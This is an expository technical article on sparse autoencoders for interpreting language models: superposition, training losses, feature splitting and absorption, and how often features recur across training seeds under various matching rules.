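# Ensembles of sparse autoencoders: why separate training runs find different features, and what boosting on residuals adds

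## Sparse autoencoders and the hope for one correct list of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that people can understand. Each trained SAE has a long list of directions, called features, and describes the larger network's state at any moment as a sum of a few of them. The list depends partly on chance, since Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with different random starting weights learn lists that only partly overlap. In response, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined several SAEs into one. Both papers relate to an older question, whether a network has a single correct set of features for an SAE to find.

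### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes an activation vector for every token. This vector is a list of $d$ numbers, or a point in $d$-dimensional space. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. The obvious way to interpret such a layer would be to write down what each neuron responds to.

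For language models this mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation. Suppose a network represents each useful property of its input as a direction in activation space. Such a direction is called a ground-truth feature, and is assumed to exist in the network whether or not anyone has found it. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. A network can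 therefore store many more ground-truth features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. This is called superposition. The interference stays low if the ground-truth features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping directions are then seldom active at once. This geometry leads to polysemantic neurons because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the architecture fixes the coordinate axes, training fixes the feature directions, and the two need not line up.

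Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in small networks. They trained a model to compress five ground-truth features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the model kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour, and the network has to tolerate that interference or filter it out. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far this carries over to real networks.

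Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one situation, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If it responds to two, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Because of this argument and failed attempts to train models without polysemantic neurons, they chose to leave the network unchanged and decompose its activations after training.

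### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE takes an activation vector $\mathbf{a}$ and returns a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ in two steps:

$$\mathbf{c} = h(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i \mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first step is the encoder, whose matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ has $m$ rows, one for each feature, where $m$ is normally larger than $d$. For each row, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the entries of $\mathbf{a}$ and adds the corresponding entry of the encoder bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$. The activation function $h$ then sets most of the results to zero, which gives the coefficients $c_i$. The second step is the decoder, which multiplies each feature $\mathbf{f}_i$, a column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, by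 its coefficient, sums the results, and adds a fixed vector, the decoder bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. The whole list of features is called the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make the following loss small, averaged over a large set of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{c}).$$

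The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation. The second penalises using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The loss uses no human labels and does not depend on what the language model later does with the activation.

The encoder is deliberately weak, with only one layer. There is no known efficient way to find the exact best sparse set of coefficients for a given dictionary. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a more powerful search would recover features that the language model cannot access, whereas a one-layer encoder has about the same power as a layer of the model. A one-layer encoder can also be trained on billions of examples.

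Suppose a sparse autoencoder has two-dimensional activations and three features, $\mathbf{f}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{f}_2 = (0, 1)$ and $\mathbf{f}_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, each of length 1. Each encoder row equals the matching feature, and the biases are zero. For the activation $\mathbf{a} = (1.3, 1.5)$, the three weighted sums are 1.3, 1.5 and $0.6 \times 1.3 + 0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.98$. If $h$ keeps only the largest, the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ is $1.98 \times (0.6, 0.8)$, or about $(1.19, 1.58)$. The residual is the difference $\mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}}$, about $(0.11, -0.08)$, and its squared length, about 0.02, is the reconstruction loss.

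The residual is different from the residual stream, which is the vector that a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, passes from layer to layer. The two terms often appear together. For example, Gadgil and colleagues take activation vectors from the residual stream and then train further SAEs on the residuals.

### Three ways to keep the coefficients sparse

The oldest method uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, together with an L1 penalty, which sets $S(\mathbf{c})$ to the sum of the coefficients. In the example, all three sums are positive, so ReLU alone would leave all three features active and the reconstruction would be $(2.49, 3.08)$, nearly twice the target. The penalty pushes training towards weights and biases that make fewer features active. But it also grows with the size of each active coefficient,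 which makes those coefficients too small. With a single active feature whose ideal coefficient is $x$, the loss $(x - c)^2 + \lambda c$ is smallest at $c = x - \lambda/2$.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that lowering the encoder bias has a similar drawback. A bias of $-1.5$ in the example would switch off the two unwanted features but also cut the third coefficient from 1.98 to 0.48. Training could also lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every feature. The usual way to prevent this is to fix every feature's length at 1.

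TopK SAEs drop the sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use an activation function that keeps the $k$ largest sums and sets the rest to zero, as the worked example did with $k = 1$. The loss is then only reconstruction error, and the researcher sets the number of active features directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach it. That number is the same for every input, however simple or complicated. Gao and colleagues used this method to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

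JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$. A sum above the threshold passes through at full size and anything below it becomes zero, so a threshold of 1.6 in the example gives the same answer as TopK. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active features, which can vary from one input to the next. The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change to one usually has no effect on any single input, so there is no signal about which way to move it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this by estimating how the *average* loss changes, using the sums that fall in a narrow window around each threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, JumpReLU's reconstructions were at least as good as TopK's at equal sparsity, and often slightly better, while randomly chosen features from the two were about equally easy to interpret. Neither test gives much reason to call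 one dictionary more correct than the other.

### Scores and known faults

Two numbers describe how well an SAE does its job. L0 is the number of features active on one input, usually reported as an average. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. Gadgil and colleagues work out a score $R_q$ for each dimension $q$ of the activation space and then average the scores over all $d$ dimensions:

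$$R_q = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[(a_q - \hat a_q)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(a_q)},$$

where the mean and the variance run over all the activation vectors in the test set. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that returned the average activation every time would score 0. For a dictionary of fixed size, a lower L0 generally costs explained variance.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately with few active features and still not be right. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could have a feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per input, but it would reveal no structure.

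Some features stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Up to 90% of their features died when they took no countermeasures, compared with 7% in the 16-million-feature SAE they trained with countermeasures.

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text.

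Feature absorption is a worse problem because a feature that looks sound can fail to activate on some of the tokens it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that is active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" has absorbed the "starts with S" direction, so the SAE activates one feature instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The paper reproduces the effect with artificial data. An SAE recovered four ground-truth features perfectly when they occurred independently, but not when one of them occurred only alongside another, even though the features were linear and sparse, as the theory requires.

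### The hope of a complete list

Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition because they wanted some way to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and they thought a promising tool would be the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features". Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal essay by one of the paper's co-authors, gives "a model will never lie" as an example of such a claim. Machine learning normally deals with average performance over a known range of inputs. A claim with "never" in it concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any the developers tried, so no number of passed tests can prove it.

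A complete list of features would offer another way to show that a model does not lie. If every computation in the model runs through features on the list, an auditor could in principle check them all and show that no feature, and no circuit built from features, produces lies. The argument fails if the list has gaps, because the mechanism for lying may depend on features that are missing. Olah himself called the idea vague and highly speculative.

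SAEs looked like a way to get the list. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with a dictionary of unlimited size would return an "idealized set of features", and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of the same set. They had some evidence that features are more than artefacts of one model. Their feature for Arabic script, which they had picked because it was easy to analyse, had a close counterpart in a second model trained from different starting weights, and the activity of the two correlated at 0.91. They took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

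The dictionaries were incomplete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

Larger dictionaries might fix incompleteness, but Paulo and Belrose tested a more basic assumption. The hope for one correct list seems to presuppose that a network has a unique, objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can uncover it. If so, training a second time should give the same features. They kept the data and its order fixed and changed only the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. SAEs that differ only in their seed are independent runs.

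The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary. In the worked example, swapping $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_3$, along with their encoder rows, leaves the SAE's reconstruction of every input unchanged. A dictionary of $m$ features has $m!$ equivalent orderings, and the seed affects which one a run ends up with. Feature 12 of one run therefore has no particular connection to feature 12 of another, and two runs that learned the same features in different orders would look different if compared position by position. Counting the features two runs share requires pairing each feature with one in the other run and setting a rule for how close a pair must be to count as the same feature.

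## What it means for two runs to share a feature

The matching rules in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) combine a score for how alike two features are with a procedure for choosing which features to pair. The choice of either one can affect how many features two runs appear to share.

The usual score is the cosine similarity of the two decoder vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{g}) = \frac{\mathbf{f} \cdot \mathbf{g}}{\lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{g} \rVert}.$$

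The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it. The usual cut-off for calling two features the same is 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between their vectors.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

The simplest procedure matches each feature $\mathbf{a}_i$ of run A to its nearest neighbour in run B, the feature $\mathbf{b}_j$ with which it has the highest cosine similarity. If that similarity is at least 0.7, $\mathbf{a}_i$ counts as shared. Several features of run A may have the same nearest neighbour.

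One-to-one matching rules that out by giving every feature exactly one partner. It uses the permutation $\pi$ that maximizes $\sum_i \cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_{\pi(i)})$. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this permutation without trying all $m!$ of them.

Suppose two runs have three features each, with these cosines:

| | $\mathbf{b}_1$ | $\mathbf{b}_2$ | $\mathbf{b}_3$ |
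|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{a}_1$ | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| $\mathbf{a}_2$ | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| $\mathbf{a}_3$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

By maximum cosine, $\mathbf{a}_1$ and $\mathbf{a}_2$ both match $\mathbf{b}_1$, so run A has two shared features. A one-to-one matching can pair $\mathbf{b}_1$ with only one of them. Pairing it with $\mathbf{a}_1$ leaves $\mathbf{a}_2$ with $\mathbf{b}_2$, for a total of $0.95 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 1.65$. Pairing it with $\mathbf{a}_2$ gives $0.60 + 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.80$, the highest possible total. The Hungarian algorithm maximises the total regardless of the cut-off, so it returns the second arrangement, in which only $\mathbf{a}_2$ passes. This makes $\mathbf{a}_1$ an orphan, although its cosine with $\mathbf{b}_1$ is the highest in the table.

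With maximum cosine, the number of shared features depends on which run we start from. If we start from run B, the best cosines are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30, so only one feature counts as shared.

The two procedures can disagree only when features of one run compete for the same counterpart. In the example, $\mathbf{a}_1$ and $\mathbf{a}_2$ must lie within about 44 degrees of each other. Such competition is rare among the pairs that matter. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that 97.8% of the features matched by either procedure were matched by both (an intersection over union of 0.978). Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the choice of procedure left their share of common features essentially unchanged. They prefer one-to-one matching on principle, while Gerasimov and colleagues use nearest neighbours because it takes much less computation.

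### Adding the encoder

Comparing decoder vectors leaves out the encoder rows, which determine when features activate. Paulo and Belrose start each SAE with every feature's row and vector equal, but training can pull them apart. They therefore compute two one-to-one matchings:

$$\mathbf{P}_{\text{dec}} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{P}} \operatorname{tr}(\mathbf{P}^{\top}\mathbf{D}_1^{\top}\mathbf{D}_2), \qquad \mathbf{P}_{\text{enc}} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{P}} \operatorname{tr}(\mathbf{P}^{\top}\mathbf{E}_1\mathbf{E}_2^{\top}).$$

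The columns of $\mathbf{D}_1$ and $\mathbf{D}_2$ are the decoder vectors of the two runs, and the rows of $\mathbf{E}_1$ and $\mathbf{E}_2$ are the encoder vectors. All of these vectors have length 1, and $\mathbf{P}$ ranges over permutations. Each trace is the sum of the cosines between matched pairs. A feature is shared if the decoder and encoder matchings pair it with the same feature and both cosines are at least 0.7, and otherwise it is an orphan.

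The cut-off has some basis in the data. In Paulo and Belrose's main comparison, the cosines of matched pairs formed a high cluster and a low one, and pairs on which the two matchings disagreed mostly had low cosines. The paper also gives machine-written explanations for some matched pairs. At a cosine similarity of 0.97, both explanations describe adverbs of frequency such as "often". At 0.75, both describe percent signs. At 0.44, one describes abbreviations in legal citations and the other describes punctuation marks. Paulo and Belrose picked these pairs by their explanation scores, so the examples illustrate the cut-off but don't test it.

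The extra conditions can greatly reduce the share of features that count as shared. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied several measures to the same three runs of SAEs trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. About 48% of features had a decoder counterpart above 0.7, but only 1.7% met the full rule of Paulo and Belrose, which adds one-to-one pairing and the encoder condition. One-to-one pairing made little difference in the language-model studies, so the encoder condition is the likelier cause of the gap.

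The share of features that two runs have in common also depends on which features are counted. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, 12.5% of all features were shared, but 22.5% of those they classed as alive. They classed a feature as alive if the cosine between its encoder row and decoder vector was more than 0.1, which excludes features that collapsed during training.

### An average instead of a count

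A cut-off treats cosines of 0.69 and 0.71 as opposites. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, avoid this by averaging the cosines after a one-to-one matching. Their mean correlation coefficient for two dictionaries of $m$ features is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{m} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| \cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_{\pi(i)}) \right|.$$

The average equals 1 exactly when the dictionaries are the same up to the order and scale of their features. In the example, it is $1.80/3 = 0.60$, from one good match, one doubtful match and one poor match. Three mediocre matches at 0.60 would give the same average, so this kind of average is not enough to determine how many features two runs share.

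The absolute value also makes a feature and its exact opposite count as a perfect match. In an SAE, neither can replace the other, because coefficients cannot be negative and the two features push the reconstruction in opposite directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses the signed cosine for SAEs and keeps the absolute value for principal components, where the sign of each direction is arbitrary.

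### The chance that a feature comes back

With only two runs, each feature gets a single yes or no. Gerasimov and colleagues replace this with a probability. They pick one run as the anchor, train $N$ more with different seeds, and count how many of these contain a counterpart for anchor feature $\mathbf{f}_i$:

$$X_i = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{f}_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}, \qquad \hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{N}.$$

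The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when run $k$ has a feature close enough to feature $i$ and 0 otherwise. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability $p_i$ of containing such a match, called the feature's reappearance probability, then the count $X_i$ follows a binomial distribution. The estimate $\hat{p}_i$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/N}$, which was at most about 0.05 in the main experiment, where $N$ was 95. A stable feature, with an estimate of at least 0.95, had to appear in at least 91 of the 95 runs, and an unstable one in at most four.

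Few research groups can train 96 SAEs per experiment. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same cosine rule with two other seeds in its main experiments and four in a check. It labels a feature stable if it matches in all the other runs and unstable if it matches in none, and it leaves the rest unlabelled. A feature that reappears 80% of the time has a 64% chance of being labelled stable with two other runs, a 41% chance with four, and almost no chance with 95. This dependence on the number of runs matters less than the figures suggest, because Gerasimov and colleagues found relatively few features with intermediate chances of reappearing.

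The probability $p_i$ reflects only differences in starting weights, because Gerasimov and colleagues gave every run the same data in the same order. It doesn't measure how likely a feature is to appear when the training text changes. It also depends on the cosine cut-off. When they raised the cut-off, the share of stable features fell and the share of unstable features rose for every type of SAE they tested, but the ranking of the types stayed the same.

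### What chance alone would give

Even random dictionaries have nearest neighbours. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, and its distribution is close to normal when $d$ is large. The largest of $F$ draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln F}$ standard deviations above the mean. The expected cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour among $F$ random directions is therefore about

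$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}.$$

For 32,768 features in 768 dimensions this gives $\sqrt{20.8/768}$, or 0.16. The approximation is slightly high, and the exact value is nearer 0.15. The chance level rises slowly with the size of the dictionary, to 0.18 for 131,072 features and 0.21 for 16.8 million. The chance level is much higher than the similarity of a typical random pair. Jedryszek and Crook put the average absolute cosine of two random directions in 512 dimensions at 0.035, whereas the nearest of 16,384 random directions to a given one would have a cosine of about 0.19.

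The chance level depends more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived a more precise formula for it, which agreed with simulated dictionaries to within 0.03% for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. For SAEs on a small 128-dimensional transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the average maximum cosine between runs levelled off at 0.73. This was 2.44 times the chance level, which implies a chance level of about 0.30.

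When a space has few dimensions, chance can account for most of a score. Song and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data with 16 ground-truth features in 8 dimensions. With that many dimensions, the nearest of 16 random directions to a given feature typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.68 with it. They report a score of 0.63 for a standard SAE, which is therefore weak evidence that it recovered anything, and 0.97 for a TopK SAE, which is well above chance.

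In large spaces, chance has little effect on counts of features above a similarity cut-off. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations from the mean for random directions, so they would produce practically no shared features. Chance affects average similarity more. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes SAEs, trained with limited computing power, whose reconstruction error seemed to have converged while the similarity of their decoders was still within 1.5% of the random level.

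Random directions are also a lenient baseline, because SAE training could make runs agree for reasons unrelated to what the language model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model, with random, untrained weights. The share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of cut-offs, so the procedure alone does not generate stable features. Automatic explanations of features could still score highly on the untrained model, so reappearance across runs better distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one.

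Restarting dead features during training can also inflate a score. When Liu did this, agreement jumped to 0.888 early in training, then fell below the level of runs without restarts. A shared seed may inflate scores too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this is why an earlier attempt to match Gemma Scope features across neighbouring layers succeeded.

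### Cases that directions get wrong

Suppose run A has the feature $\mathbf{f} = (1, 0)$ and run B has split it into $\mathbf{g}_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $\mathbf{g}_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$. Each new feature has cosine 0.8 with $\mathbf{f}$, and $0.625(\mathbf{g}_1 + \mathbf{g}_2) = \mathbf{f}$. Neither maximum cosine nor one-to-one matching shows that one feature became two. Maximum cosine counts all three features as shared, although neither $\mathbf{g}_1$ nor $\mathbf{g}_2$ can replace $\mathbf{f}$ on its own. One-to-one matching pairs $\mathbf{f}$ with one of the new features, and the other probably becomes an orphan because it has to be matched with a different feature from run A.

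Rotation is harder to detect. Suppose run A has the perpendicular features $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and run B has the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. Each feature has a partner at cosine 0.71, so both pass a threshold of 0.7, yet the two runs represent the same activations differently. Run A can reconstruct the activation $(1, 0)$ perfectly with one feature. Run B's best reconstruction with non-negative coefficients is 0.71 times its first feature, which gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ and misses half of the squared length.

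The problem is worse with absolute cosines, because a perpendicular pair of features passes a 0.7 cut-off after *any* rotation within its plane. Each old feature is always within 45 degrees of one of the new ones or its opposite. In three dimensions some rotations fail, since a direction can be 55 degrees from all three axes, a cosine of 0.58. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 would exclude the 45-degree rotation but still admit one of 40 degrees.

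Two features can also point the same way and be active on different inputs. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, argues that the standard cosine scores conflate the alignment of decoder vectors with the behaviour of the encoder. In two comparisons of Gemma Scope dictionaries that differ in width or sparsity target, *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) matched features with a cosine above 0.7. Both features had their strongest activation at the same position in the text for only 42.7% and 38.8% of pairs, even though the median cosines were 0.90 and 0.87. Agreement rose with similarity, from about 11% for cosines between 0.5 and 0.6 to between 52% and 60% for cosines above 0.9. This test is demanding, because two features with nearly identical activity can still peak at different positions.

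### Matching by behaviour

Researchers can make a less strict comparison by running the same data through both SAEs and correlating two features' coefficients across all the inputs, as Bricken and colleagues did for their Arabic-script feature. This co-activation measure needs no common activation space, so it also works between different models. A high correlation does not show that the two features have the same effect on the network.

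An ablation test compares features by their effects on the network's output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched features one-to-one by decoder cosine, subtracted one feature's contribution from a layer, ran the rest of the network and recorded the change in output. Li then did the same with the feature's partner from another run. A pair's error is the squared distance between the two changes, divided by the squared size of the first, and the pair passes if this is at most 0.25. For example, a partner whose effect has the same direction as the first feature's but half the size just passes.

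The networks were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors. Across three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of 2,560 matched pairs passed. No pair passed when Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder vectors had stayed random, or shuffled the partners among trained features.

Li also grouped the pairs by whether the decoder and encoder cosines both exceeded 0.7, a rule close to Paulo and Belrose's. In the three main settings, no pair that missed this threshold passed the ablation test, but 41%, 21% and 11% of the pairs that met it also failed. Meeting the 0.7 rule was therefore necessary but not sufficient for similar effects in these networks. The highest failure rate came from unusually dense SAEs, with 552 features active at once, so it may not apply to the sparser dictionaries common in language-model research.

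The reason is visible in what the two features add at the layer itself. Let $c$ be the cosine of their decoder vectors, $\rho$ the cosine of their coefficients across all inputs, and $r$ the ratio of the overall size of the partner's coefficients to that of the first feature's. With decoder vectors of length 1, the relative squared difference between their contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

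This error is zero only if the features point the same way, are active on the same inputs and are equally strong. Even with the best possible $r$, it cannot fall below $1 - c^2\rho^2$, so an error of at most 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. The features rotated by 45 degrees fail because their error is at least 0.5. Features that match perfectly in direction can also fail. Li made copies of SAEs that kept the decoder vectors in place but moved the encoder rows to other features. Every pair had a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed the ablation test.

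Computing this layer error takes much less compute than running the later layers for every ablation, and predictions using a cut-off of 0.25 were wrong about the ablation result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li added this analysis after seeing the main results, but the predictions were still more accurate than those from a rule based on directions alone when tested on new images and on a second sample of features. The layer error can't fully replace running the later layers, since one pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and the discrepancy persisted on new images.

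Li also tested whether split features explained the failures, by letting several features of the second run together replace one feature of the first. In the setting with the most passes, a weighted combination of the whole second dictionary raised the number of passes from 1,790 to 1,852. Among pairs with a cosine below 0.7, it turned at most 11 failures into passes in any setting. Simple splitting was therefore a minor cause of disagreement in these SAEs.

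Optimal transport is a matching method that allows splits. It treats each dictionary as a set of weights over its features and finds the way to move one set onto the other with the smallest total distance, so a feature's weight can go to several counterparts. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses it to match features across layers of a language model. It checks the matches by substituting one feature for its partner and measuring the effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions.

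For independent runs, Gerasimov and colleagues cite *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, an anonymous 2026 submission to the journal TMLR. The paper compares cosine and optimal-transport matching of features and judges both by ablation effects and substitution tests.

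## How much the features of independent runs overlap

Paulo and Belrose ran their main comparison on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth layer's MLP, the feedforward network that adds its output to the residual stream. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Under their rule, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree, 42% of the features were shared.

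Many of the orphans differed substantially from the features they were paired with. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 for features that had the same partner in both matchings and 0.33 for those that had different partners. An earlier blog post on the same work by EleutherAI, the authors' research group, reported an overlap of about 53%, so the exact figure probably depends on details of the set-up.

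Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs with new seeds. About 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. The chance must therefore vary greatly between features, with some recurring in almost every run and others in hardly any.

The share of features found in only one run falls as runs are added, and a power law that levels off above zero fits this decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some features would stay unique to their run however many runs were added, although nine runs are few to extrapolate from. The 35% of features found in only one of the nine runs includes some that more runs would find again, since a feature with a 10% chance of reappearing in each run has a 43% chance of being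 missing from all eight others.

Paulo and Belrose found the lowest overlap in the largest model they tested, Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in that model, shared only 30% of their features.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on a billion tokens. On average, a feature's probability of reappearing in another run was about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The other 38% were spread thinly between those thresholds, and their average must be somewhere above 0.6 for the overall average to be 0.75.

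This average can be compared directly with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, because averaging the reappearance probabilities of all the features in one run gives the same number as finding the share of them that has a match in each other run and averaging those shares. A typical pair of GPT-2 runs therefore overlapped by 75%.

The two studies differ in several ways, some of which cannot explain the gap. Paulo and Belrose trained on eight times as many tokens, but longer training increases overlap. Their dictionaries were twice as large, but Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 features at layer 7 of a version of Pythia-160M. Of those features, 57% were stable, meaning they reappeared at least 95% of the time. So with nearly the same model and the same dictionary size, the average overlap was at least 54%, still above 42%.

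The difference in matching rules is a more likely explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder vectors, whereas Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder vectors to match, which can only lower the overlap. Jedryszek and Crook, who measure overlap both ways, describe requiring both to match as the stricter criterion.

The site in the network may also matter, because one study used MLP outputs and the other used the residual stream. Paulo and Belrose compared the two sites and found more overlap at the MLPs in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia. The published results do not separate the effect of the site from that of the rule. The 42% and 75% figures measure different things in different SAEs, so neither should be read as a general overlap rate.

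A stricter cosine cut-off lowers the measured overlap further. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts two features as a match only if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.9. For SAEs with 16,384 features, the average overlap over 15 pairs of runs was 20% after 200 million training activations, and it was still rising.

### Dictionary size, sparsity and depth

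Paulo and Belrose changed one setting at a time on Pythia-160M. Overlap fell as they increased the dictionary size and as they raised $k$, the number of features active at once. It was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last one.

Separate runs find almost all the same features when the dictionary is very small. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes SAEs with 15 features, trained with five seeds on sentence-level activations from a 7-billion-parameter language model. On average, 93.3% of features matched between two runs.

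In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the share of features that matched across seeds fell from 91.8% in a dictionary of 512 features to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. Part of the last drop may come from $k$, which was 32 in the two smaller dictionaries and 64 in the largest. The number of matching features still rose with dictionary size, from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a less regular effect of dictionary size. They compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features at three layers in each of three models. The larger dictionary had a smaller stable share in seven of the nine cases and a larger one in the other two. The largest fall and the largest rise were both in Pythia-160M. At layer 7, the stable share fell from 51% to 32%, while the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%. At layer 4, the stable share rose from 42% to 63%.

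Small differences in these figures may not be meaningful. For layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 features, 45% of features were stable and 8% were unstable in this sweep, compared with 52% and 10% in another part of the same paper.

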